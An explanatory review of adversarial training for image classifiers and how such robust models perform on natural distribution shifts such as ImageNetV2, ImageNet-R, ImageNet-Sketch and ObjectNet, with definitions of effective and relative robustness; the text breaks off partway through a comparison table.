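# How adversarially trained image classifiers perform on renditions, sketches, replicated test sets and transfer tasks

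## Robust models, shifted test sets and how robustness is scored

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Since about 2010, researchers have compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen utensils. Classifiers train on roughly 1.2 million of these photographs. Clean accuracy is the share of 50,000 separate validation images that a classifier labels correctly. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that is the usual baseline in this field, reaches about 76%.

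Someone who knows the weights of such a network can usually make it name the wrong class by shifting every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, in a direction computed to raise the network's error. The altered image is an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the network on images altered, within a fixed limit, to raise its loss as much as possible. Researchers call the result a robust model, and a classifier of the same kind without this training a standard model.

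Adversarial training prepares image classifiers for changes computed by an algorithm. Researchers disagree about how well it prepares them for other changes, such as a cartoon of a lighthouse, a chair photographed from above, or a new set of ordinary photographs. Some find that robust models perform on new images just as their clean accuracy predicts. Others find that robust models do better on drawings and other renditions, do worse when backgrounds and viewpoints change, or learn features that adapt better to new tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the test sets and scores that studies use.

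### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x and their labels y. The loss, usually the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside this objective:

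$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution of labelled images, δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each image, the attacker picks the change in S that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to keep this worst loss small. If the worst loss is low for every image, no change in S can fool the network, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

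In practice, S nearly always contains Lp-bounded perturbations, which are pixel changes whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm limits the change to each colour value, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate much of it in a few pixels.

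Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which for an L-infinity budget repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The procedure starts at the image or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and the next round begins. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

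The loss has many local maxima around an image, so the procedure could stop at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not find changes to the image that raise the loss much further. The experiments support this conjecture well but do not prove it.

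The outer minimisation is simpler. The attack alters each training batch, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their original labels.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including a standard ResNet-50 and several robust versions of it, under 213 test conditions. It reports adversarial accuracy as the average accuracy on images altered by four mild attacks, two with L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and two with L2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5.

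| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 21.2% |
| Robust, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | about 60% |
| Robust, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Robust, L2, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 56.3% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and doubling the budget doubles the drop. Robust models therefore start every comparison on new images with much lower clean accuracy than the standard models they came from. Because the attacks are mild, hardly any of the larger budget's benefit appears here.

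### Five test sets

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a replicated test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether a decade of tuning on the same validation images had inflated accuracy scores. They ran the same kinds of queries on Flickr, kept to images uploaded in a similar period, and showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk grids of 48 candidates with nearly the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction who picked it for its class is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then drew ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

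Every classifier tested did worse on the new set, most of them by 11 to 14 points. The order of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. A second set, drawn from the same pool of candidates, included only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. On a third set, made of the ten most-selected images per class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets hold correctly labelled photographs, so a small change in how human annotators filter images can move scores by 14 points.

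Later work offers explanations for part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was made. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNetV2 having more images with several valid labels, of which the usual scoring accepts only one. Both findings concern classifiers in general, so they don't show whether a robust model does better on ImageNetV2 than a standard model with the same clean accuracy.

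ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") deliberately includes the paintings, drawings and other non-photographic images that annotators of the original ImageNet were told to reject. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy". Crowd workers picked out the true examples, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The set has 30,000 images in 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It leaves out the other classes for practical reasons. Renditions of a strawberry are easier to find than renditions of a radiator, for example, and annotators cannot reliably tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Because the renditions have no matching photographs and cover only 200 classes, the natural baseline is accuracy on the ordinary validation images of those classes. Recent studies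 keep this convention. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, restricts predictions to those 200 classes on both sets.

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes with 50 images each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. They wanted to remove colour and texture, which a network can detect in small patches, while keeping the object's overall shape. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, with mirrored duplicates and some faulty images removed, so the two test sets are not fully independent.

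*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, introduces a test set with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. These controls prevent classifiers from relying on the places and angles in which photographers usually show an object. When object detectors were tested on ObjectNet, their performance dropped by 40–45% relative to other benchmarks. Taori and colleagues score models on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. They note that a substantial drop remains after accounting for published doubts about the quality of some labels.

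The fifth set, ImageNet-A, collects photographs that classifiers get wrong rather than images on a theme. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They discarded every photograph that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly, or for which either gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 images of each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, and chose clear, single-object photographs by hand. For dragonflies, the network filter cut 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the 15-image limit cut those to 1,452, and hand selection left 80. They estimated human accuracy on the finished set of 7,500 images at about 90%. Despite the paper's title, the images are unaltered and have little to do with the adversarial examples used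 in adversarial training.

The filter makes ImageNet-A an awkward test for robust models. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower clean accuracy than a standard ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing. Above that level, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The robust ResNet-50s in the table all have lower clean accuracy than the standard model, so their low scores on ImageNet-A largely result from how the set was built.

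### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues call a change of test data a natural distribution shift if it uses only unmodified images, and a synthetic one if it alters existing images to test robustness. A cartoon counts as natural under this definition because an artist drew it, rather than an algorithm deriving it from a test photograph. The main synthetic benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ordinary validation images at five levels of severity.

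Synthetic and natural shifts are worth treating separately. A developer can generate synthetic corruptions from a formula and train on them, but the benefit may not extend to other shifts. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on some of the corruptions, the networks mostly became robust to those and gained little on the rest. No formula describes natural shifts, and even for ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues could not say which properties of the new photographs make them harder. Adversarial perturbations are also synthetic, so high adversarial accuracy shows that a robust model copes with the sort of change it trained on, and whether this carries over to natural shifts needs separate evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute that the two kinds differ as much as Taori and colleagues suggest, citing among other things real blurry photographs on which accuracy tracked performance on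 synthetic blur.

Human accuracy provides a reference point for at least one natural shift, from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people on the full 1,000-class task and tested them on both sets. The people did equally well on the two, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 classes of objects, rather than organisms, human accuracy was 4% above the best model on ImageNet and 10% above it on ImageNetV2. The best models in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) beat the best of these labellers across all ImageNet classes, though not on the object classes. That comparison uses the original validation images, so it does not show that the ImageNetV2 gap has closed. Equal human accuracy on both sets still implies that a good enough classifier need not lose accuracy on ImageNetV2.

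### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues motivate their scores with two hypothetical models. Model A gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but that may be entirely because B is a better classifier in general. A's accuracy drops less, by 5 points against 14, but the size of the drop is also a poor score because a classifier that guesses at random has no drop.

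Their answer is to compare each model with what standard models of the same clean accuracy achieve. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted set. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect of a standard model with clean accuracy x. A model with ρ = 0 does as well as its clean accuracy predicts. If the shifted set covers only some of the classes, as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet do, acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary validation images of the same classes.

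To find β, they take only standard models: 78 networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set, without extra data and without any method aimed at robustness. They convert both accuracies of each model with the logit transform, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit a straight line through the resulting points. In formula,

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

with slope w and intercept b from the fit. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to win, and it keeps every prediction between those limits. A straight line on raw accuracies does not. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, acc₂ = 1.11 · acc₁ − 20.2%, predicts negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. Within the range of real models the points lie remarkably close to the logit line, with r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

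Why a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² across a test set, and each classifier j has a skill s_j. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s_j − difficulty), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of classifier j works out as

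$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of Φ (the probit, a close relative of the logit) gives a quantity that is linear in skill. For two test sets with different μ and σ, both quantities are linear in the same skill, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Under this account, a classifier above the line is more accurate on the new images than its general skill implies, and ρ should measure this difference.

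Two networks from the ImageNetV2 experiment can illustrate how models A and B are scored. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. After the logit transform, the line through them has slope 0.91 and intercept −0.48. It predicts 66.5% for a third network, ResNet-152, whose measured accuracy was 67.0%. For model A the line gives β(80%) = 68.6%, so ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points. For model B, β(90%) = 82.0%, so ρ = 76 − 82.0 = −6.0 points. Model A is more robust by this measure, despite its lower shifted accuracy. Recht's raw-accuracy line gives B a ρ of −3.7 points instead. The two lines agree at 80% but differ at 90%, which is beyond the most accurate model in that experiment, so ρ is less reliable outside the accuracy range of the standard models used to fit the line.

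Scoring robust ResNet-50s raises a related problem at lower clean accuracies. Most have clean accuracies between about 45% and 70%, where the standard models in the testbed are old or very small networks, such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet, or ResNet-50s trained on a fraction of the data. Measuring a robust model against the fitted line therefore means comparing a large network that lost accuracy in exchange for robustness with networks whose accuracy was limited by their architecture or training data. Taori and colleagues warn that for some shifts the baseline may depend on more than clean accuracy, for instance on architecture.

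Effective robustness alone also cannot tell a user whether adversarial training was worth doing. For that, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying an intervention to f, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

which is simply the change in shifted accuracy. The two scores can have opposite signs. Take a standard model with 76% clean accuracy that sits on the illustrative line, at 64% on the shifted set. Adversarial training brings its clean accuracy down to 62%, for which the line predicts 49%. Say the robust model actually gets 55%. Then ρ = 55 − 49 = +6 points, and τ = 55 − 64 = −9 points. The robust model beats standard models of its own clean accuracy, yet anyone who wanted the highest accuracy on the shifted images should have kept the original. Taori and colleagues found this pattern for many adversarially trained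 models on video frames.

Combining the definitions shows exactly how much ρ a robust model needs:

$$\tau(f')=\rho(f')-\rho(f)-\big(\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big)$$

The term in the large brackets is the loss in shifted accuracy expected from the drop in clean accuracy alone. It is 15 points in the example, so adversarial training improves the shifted accuracy of a model that started on the line only if the resulting ρ exceeds 15 points. Two studies with identical accuracy measurements can therefore reach different conclusions about whether adversarial training helps if one uses ρ and the other uses τ. Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should make both positive.

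### Transfer to new tasks

Pretrained networks also serve as starting points for tasks with other classes, such as identifying types of aircraft or food. In fixed-feature transfer, a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new linear classifier on its features. In full-network transfer, the developer fine-tunes all of the network's weights on the new task. Both methods train on labelled examples of the new task, so researchers usually compare robust and standard starting points by their accuracy on that task, without a fitted line.

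## The case that adversarial training adds no robustness to natural shifts

In 2020, Taori and colleagues concluded that the robustness methods of the time, including adversarial training, did little or nothing for accuracy under most natural distribution shifts. A method that made networks more robust would lift them above the line fitted to standard models' clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. Adversarially trained models mostly fall on that line, at a lower point because adversarial training has reduced their clean accuracy.

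### The testbed

Testing the 204 models under 213 conditions produced about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times the size of earlier comparisons. Most of the conditions use the ordinary validation images, corrupted at several strengths. Seven are natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four built from video frames.

By the paper's count, 78 standard models, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, define the baseline β. Another 86 use an intervention meant to increase robustness, and 30 were trained on far more images than the usual ImageNet training set contains. Adversarially trained networks are a minority of the 86. The others include networks trained on blurred, noisy or greyscale images, networks trained on patchworks of two photographs, and networks with extra filters that make them less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

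Taori and colleagues had many standard models for comparison, so they could check whether a method's gain on a difficult test set went beyond its gain in clean accuracy. In many cases it did not.

### Robust models on ImageNetV2

The line fits the ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly (r² of 1.00), so differences in architecture have almost no effect there beyond their effect on clean accuracy. The table lists the standard ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained networks. "Free" adversarial training is a variant that needs less computation because it updates the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient computation. Feature denoising adds layers that filter noise out of the network's intermediate features. The last column adds each ρ to the accuracy predicted by the AlexNet–PNASNet line of the previous section, so its figures are approximate.

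| Model | Clean accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) | Approximate ImageNetV2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13% | −0.77 | 63% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 62.42% | +0.53 | 50% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 47.91% | +1.35 | 38% |
| ResNet-50, "free" adversarial training | 60.49% | −0.03 | 48% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.34% | +0.58 | 50% |
| ResNet-152, the same with feature denoising | 65.32% | +0.38 | 53% |
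| ResNeXt-101, with feature denoising | 68.33% | −0.11 | 55% |

Every robust model in the table lies within 1.4 points of the baseline. Standard models can be almost as far from it, and GoogLeNet, an older standard network, has a ρ of +1.01. The largest value, +1.35, belongs to the network with the lowest clean accuracy, and it is doubtful that adversarial training is the cause. ResNet-50s that lost clean accuracy by training on blurred images have a similar ρ, between +1.2 and +1.5 depending on the kind of blur. The baseline is also least reliable at this network's clean accuracy of 47.9%, where it is based only on ResNet-50s trained on a fraction of ImageNet.

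Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a robust model with a ρ near zero loses nearly as much accuracy on the shifted images. The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255 gets about 50% on ImageNetV2, against about 63% for the standard ResNet-50, so its τ is roughly −13 points. With a budget of 8/255, the loss is about 25 points. The 4/255 model would need a ρ of nearly 14 points to match the standard network, but its ρ is half a point. The standard network is therefore the better choice for labeling ordinary new photographs when no attacker is expected.

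These small numbers could still contain a weak trend, with the models that best resist attack sitting slightly higher above the line. Taori and colleagues checked by correlating resistance to the four mild attacks with ρ on ImageNetV2 across all the non-standard models. The Pearson coefficient is r = −0.05, and taking the attacks one at a time gives values between −0.05 and 0.01. Average accuracy on corrupted images also correlates only weakly with ρ, at 0.24. Most of the models in this calculation never trained on attacked images, so the result mainly shows that resistance to attack in general is not a useful proxy for robustness to new photographs, at least for ImageNetV2.

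The testbed also contains networks trained on adversarial images without losing clean accuracy. AdvProp adds adversarial images to the clean training images instead of replacing them. EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, reaches 85.09% clean accuracy with AdvProp and 84.33% with an ordinary automated augmentation scheme. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is +0.66 with AdvProp and +0.32 without, so it stays within a point of the baseline in a range where many standard models have similarly high clean accuracy. This makes it less likely that the near-zero results of the robust ResNets come from a baseline that fits badly at low accuracies.

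### The exception: neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training did produce a clear gain in ρ on two test sets made from video, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each consists of short runs of frames that people see as nearly identical, and human experts checked that the object stays in view and matches its label. One frame in each run is the anchor. A network's standard accuracy is its accuracy on the anchors (1,109 in the first set and 2,530 in the second). Its shifted accuracy is the share of runs in which it correctly labels the anchor and every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.

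The Lp-robust models have an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues found that resistance to attack correlates strongly with ρ on these sets (0.84 and 0.70), although it did not predict ρ on ImageNetV2. The correlation probably arises because the video tests resemble adversarial attacks. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes across the whole picture, and the score uses the worst frame in each sequence, much as an attacker uses the worst perturbation within the budget. Taori and colleagues chose the video sets for this similarity.

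Even so, τ is negative on average. Among the ResNet-50 variants, which can all be compared with the same standard network, it averages −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Their average ρ is 4.3 points on the first set and 3.9 on the second, lower than for the whole group of robust models. If the standard ResNet-50 sits close to the line, the robust networks' lower anchor accuracy must reduce their accuracy under the shift by about 13 points on the first set and about 5 on the second, and the gain in ρ recovers only part of that. The average loss on YTBB-Robust is small, and some of the robust ResNet-50s do better there than the standard one.

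The anchor frames also serve as test sets without their neighbours. On those of YTBB-Robust, an L2-robust and an L-infinity-robust ResNet-50 both have a ρ of 6.4 points, but most of the robust models have lower accuracy than the standard one. Simpler methods did better. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images has a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of +6.3, and training on greyscale images gave 6.9 and +1.8. The line fits these frames less well than ImageNetV2 (r² of 0.83), partly because the classes match ImageNet's poorly, so a few points of ρ mean less here. None of these training methods kept its advantage on the other natural shifts.

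### What larger training sets added

The only intervention that raised ρ on several natural shifts was training on much more, and more varied, data, and even its gains on ImageNetV2 are small. ResNeXt networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images have a ρ of about 1.5 points, and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has 2.1. EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student, in which one network labels 300 million extra images and a new network learns from those labels, has 1.1. Its accuracy falls by 7.5 points from the ordinary test set to ImageNetV2, compared with a baseline prediction of 8.6.

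These values are all within a point of the +1.35 for the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. The models differ mainly in clean accuracy, which is between 82% and 86% for the Instagram models and 48% for the robust ResNet-50. The Instagram models are therefore also far more accurate on the shifted images.

More data does not reliably add robustness either. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection of 300 million Google images as Noisy Student has a ρ of −0.23. To test whether quantity alone matters, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and others on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell each time, but ρ did not change. The variety of images or labels may matter more than their number, or the benefit may appear only once a network has nearly exhausted the original training set. The experiments do not distinguish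 between these explanations.

### Objections from the reviewers

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the study relies almost entirely on ImageNet, a carefully curated dataset that limits how much natural variation a test can contain. The reviewer asked for a wider range of data and mentioned face recognition. Taori and colleagues kept to ImageNet classes, which another reviewer defended as the standard approach in the field. They acknowledge in the published paper that they tested only a small selection of the possible shifts. The first reviewer also asked why transfer learning could not solve the problem. Taori and colleagues reply that a developer may have no images from the new setting to adapt to, and that people cope with new settings without any.

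A second group of objections concerns the baseline. One reviewer found the fitted line cumbersome and doubted that it was the best way to control for clean accuracy. A single line does not fit ImageNet-A, where Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate pieces, and a future test set might need another shape. The reviewer also noted that the paper gives no general rule for choosing τ's comparison network when the intervention is itself a new architecture. The paper's own comparisons use variants of ResNet-50.

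The choice of baseline matters less for adversarial training than it may seem. The definition of τ uses no fitted line, and the obvious comparison for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the same network without adversarial training. A different baseline could move a robust model's ρ by a point or two, but it could not turn a 13-point loss on ImageNetV2 into a gain.

The same reviewer asked whether some individual synthetic shifts predict natural ones, even if the averages do not. The published paper includes this analysis, which shows that a few of them do to some extent. Extra accuracy on artificially brightened images correlates with ρ on ImageNetV2 at up to 0.56. But the ResNet-50 trained on brightened images has a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, so this training did not produce the higher ρ that the correlation would suggest.

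A third reviewer strongly supported the paper but objected to ImageNetV2 as the main example. By then another group had published the correction for statistical bias that shrinks the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to 3.6 points. If that is right, ImageNetV2 has little shift left for any method to overcome, and a ρ near zero there is weak evidence about harder cases. The reviewer softened this view after learning that people label ImageNet and ImageNetV2 equally well, but still would have preferred ObjectNet as the main example.

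The objection is especially strong for adversarial training because ImageNetV2 is the natural shift most like the original test set. The evidence that adversarial training adds no robustness is strongest on ImageNetV2 and weakens as the images look less like ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R appeared after the submission deadline. When Taori and colleagues added it and ImageNet-Sketch to the testbed, several robust models were well above the line on both.

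### The same question on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from outside ImageNet. It is a public ranking of robust models, with a library for downloading them. The ranking uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four strong attacks, because weaker attacks had made many published defences look better than they were. Croce and colleagues also tested the models on unattacked images from CIFAR-10 and three altered versions of it: CIFAR-10.1, a replicated test set; CINIC-10, which takes its images from a different source; and CIFAR-10-C, a set of synthetic corruptions.

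Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher accuracy on the altered versions, while Taori and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.05. Croce and colleagues still write that their conclusions "qualitatively agree" with those of Taori and colleagues. The results differ because Croce and colleagues did not subtract the accuracy expected from clean accuracy. They note that higher adversarial accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy among these models, which alone would raise accuracy on a replicated test set. Their plots therefore fit the view that clean accuracy drives the result, but do not test it. The one clear benefit of robust models over standard ones was on the synthetic corruptions, especially for models with an L2 budget.

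The drop in accuracy found on ImageNet also does not always occur on CIFAR-10. The best L2-robust model in the ranking, with a budget of 0.5 and extra training images, reaches 95.74% clean accuracy, against 94.78% for the standard model. If such a network stays on the line, its robustness does not lower its accuracy on new photographs. The comparison slightly favors adversarial training, because the standard model had no extra images. In the L-infinity ranking, at 8/255, every highly robust model still had noticeably lower clean accuracy.

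### Attacks on shifted images

All the evidence so far concerns images that haven't been attacked. Most people who use adversarial training want protection from an attacker, who can start from a drawing or an oddly framed photograph as easily as from a validation image. Croce and colleagues attacked images from the CIFAR-10 variants, using the same attack and perturbation budget as on CIFAR-10. The standard model had 0% accuracy on every variant. The robust models kept a substantial part of their adversarial accuracy, and those that resisted attack best on CIFAR-10 also did so on the variants.

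*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to ImageNet and to 706 models, of which 56 are ImageNet models with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and nearly all the rest are CIFAR-10 models. For ImageNet, it uses four natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet) and 15 synthetic corruptions at five levels of severity. Li and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on every set with and without an attack within the training budget. This takes 80 rounds of attack per model, which would be too slow with AutoAttack, so they used an attack about 32 times faster. Its results differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average on ordinary test images.

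The overall figure for shifted data is the mean of two averages, one over the natural shifts and one over the corruptions. Half of it therefore reflects synthetic noise, blur and the like, and it should not be read as a score for natural shifts alone. These are the results for four of the ImageNet models:

| Robust model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, shifted images | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary images | Adversarial accuracy, shifted images |
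|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 45.8% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 23.4% |
| ViT-B | 72.8% | 39.9% | 45.9% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 28.4% | 32.0% | 9.2% |

Swin-L and ViT-B are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and ConvNeXt-L is a modern convolutional network. Robust models had improved considerably since the 2020 testbed, and the best of these has higher clean accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison. The benchmark doesn't include a standard Swin-L, so Swin-L's τ can't be calculated from these results.

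Across the ImageNet models, adversarial accuracy is on average 27 percentage points lower on shifted images than on ordinary ones. The most robust networks lose the most points, with Swin-L losing 36 compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, the more robust networks keep a larger share of their adversarial accuracy, 39% for Swin-L compared with 29% for the ResNet-50. Both networks keep more of their accuracy on unattacked images, 58% and 44% respectively, so the shift reduces adversarial accuracy proportionally more.

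For most shifts, adversarial accuracy on ordinary images predicts adversarial accuracy on shifted ones well. A straight line fits with an R² above 0.9, which is close to the relationship that Taori and colleagues found for clean accuracy among standard models. The fit is weak for fog, contrast and noise, and also for ImageNet-A, probably in part because of the filter used to build that set. Clean accuracy has only a weak relationship with adversarial accuracy on shifted images for ImageNet and no useful relationship for CIFAR-10, because the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness differs across networks. A developer therefore has to attack the model at least on ordinary images to estimate how it will withstand attack on shifted ones.

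Li and colleagues extended the line to a hypothetical network with 100% adversarial accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, such a network would reach about 43% on shifted images. For fog, the slope is roughly 0.1, so ten more points of adversarial accuracy on ordinary images would bring one more point in fog. The 43% is a long extrapolation, since the best network they tested reaches 60% on ordinary images. They also fitted the line to raw percentages, without the logit transform. The shallow slope among existing models is firmer evidence than the predicted 43% limit.

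Few methods moved a network away from this line. Li and colleagues computed a version of ρ for adversarial accuracy, with a baseline fitted to robust models, so a typical robust model scores zero rather than a standard one. Among four ImageNet architectures trained with the same recipe, scores ranged from −1.3 points for a ResNet-152 to +1.5 for ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, more training images raised the score by less than half a point. Variation regularisation, which penalises large differences between a network's responses to perturbed versions of the same image, had the best result among the training methods, at only about 1.5 points.

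The benchmark also includes two methods that had led a ranking for accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The better one, CARD-Deck, uses compressed networks and gets 83.5% on the shifted sets, compared with 79.0% for the best robust model. Under attack, its accuracy is 1.0% on ordinary images and 0.5% on shifted ones. A network can therefore handle shifted images with no defence against attack. The robust ResNet-50s do resist attack but gain nothing on ImageNetV2.

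## The case that adversarial training helps on renditions and sketches

On paintings, cartoons and line drawings, robust models do far better than their clean accuracy predicts, and many of them beat the standard network of the same architecture. Some of the evidence comes from an appendix in which Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to their testbed and found several adversarially trained networks with a positive ρ on both sets and also a positive τ.

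Three networks from the feature-denoising project stood out. On ImageNet-R, the best of them has a ρ of 22.7 points, the highest of any model trained without extra data. Its τ is +5.7, meaning it labels more renditions correctly than its standard counterpart, although it is much worse on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues write that adversarial robustness and denoising layers may be a workable approach to renditions and sketches, but they leave open how and why robustness to tiny pixel changes would help with a cartoon.

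An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, the variant that adds adversarial images to the clean ones, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the best accuracy of any model trained without extra data, with a ρ of 7.5 points. Some networks trained on far more images had a ρ of up to 29.1 points, but their training images may have included renditions.

A result in the appendix seems to point the other way, since resistance to attack correlates only weakly with ρ on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard models (r = 0.30). But as on ImageNetV2, few of these models were trained on attacked images, and some of the highest values of ρ belong to networks trained on extra data. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with a large gain from adversarial training itself. A better test compares each robust network with a standard one of the same architecture.

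### Standard and robust versions of the same architecture

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made many such comparisons possible with its benchmark, ARES-Bench, which covers 55 ImageNet models from four convolutional and four transformer families. The researchers trained twelve networks adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their attack takes three gradient steps of two thirds of the budget each, just enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Eleven of the twelve have a counterpart in the benchmark with standard training, the same architecture and the same 1.2 million training images. Other training settings may differ, because the researchers obtained most of the standard networks already trained.

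Each model then labelled ten test sets. Three contain ordinary photographs: the validation images, the same images with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2. The researchers class ImageNet-R as one of four real-world shifts. They group ImageNet-Sketch with the synthesised shifts, along with the corruptions, although it is a natural shift by Taori and colleagues' definition.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard → robust | ImageNet-R, standard → robust | ImageNet-Sketch, standard → robust |
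|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 35.4% → 40.3% | 23.0% → 21.8% |
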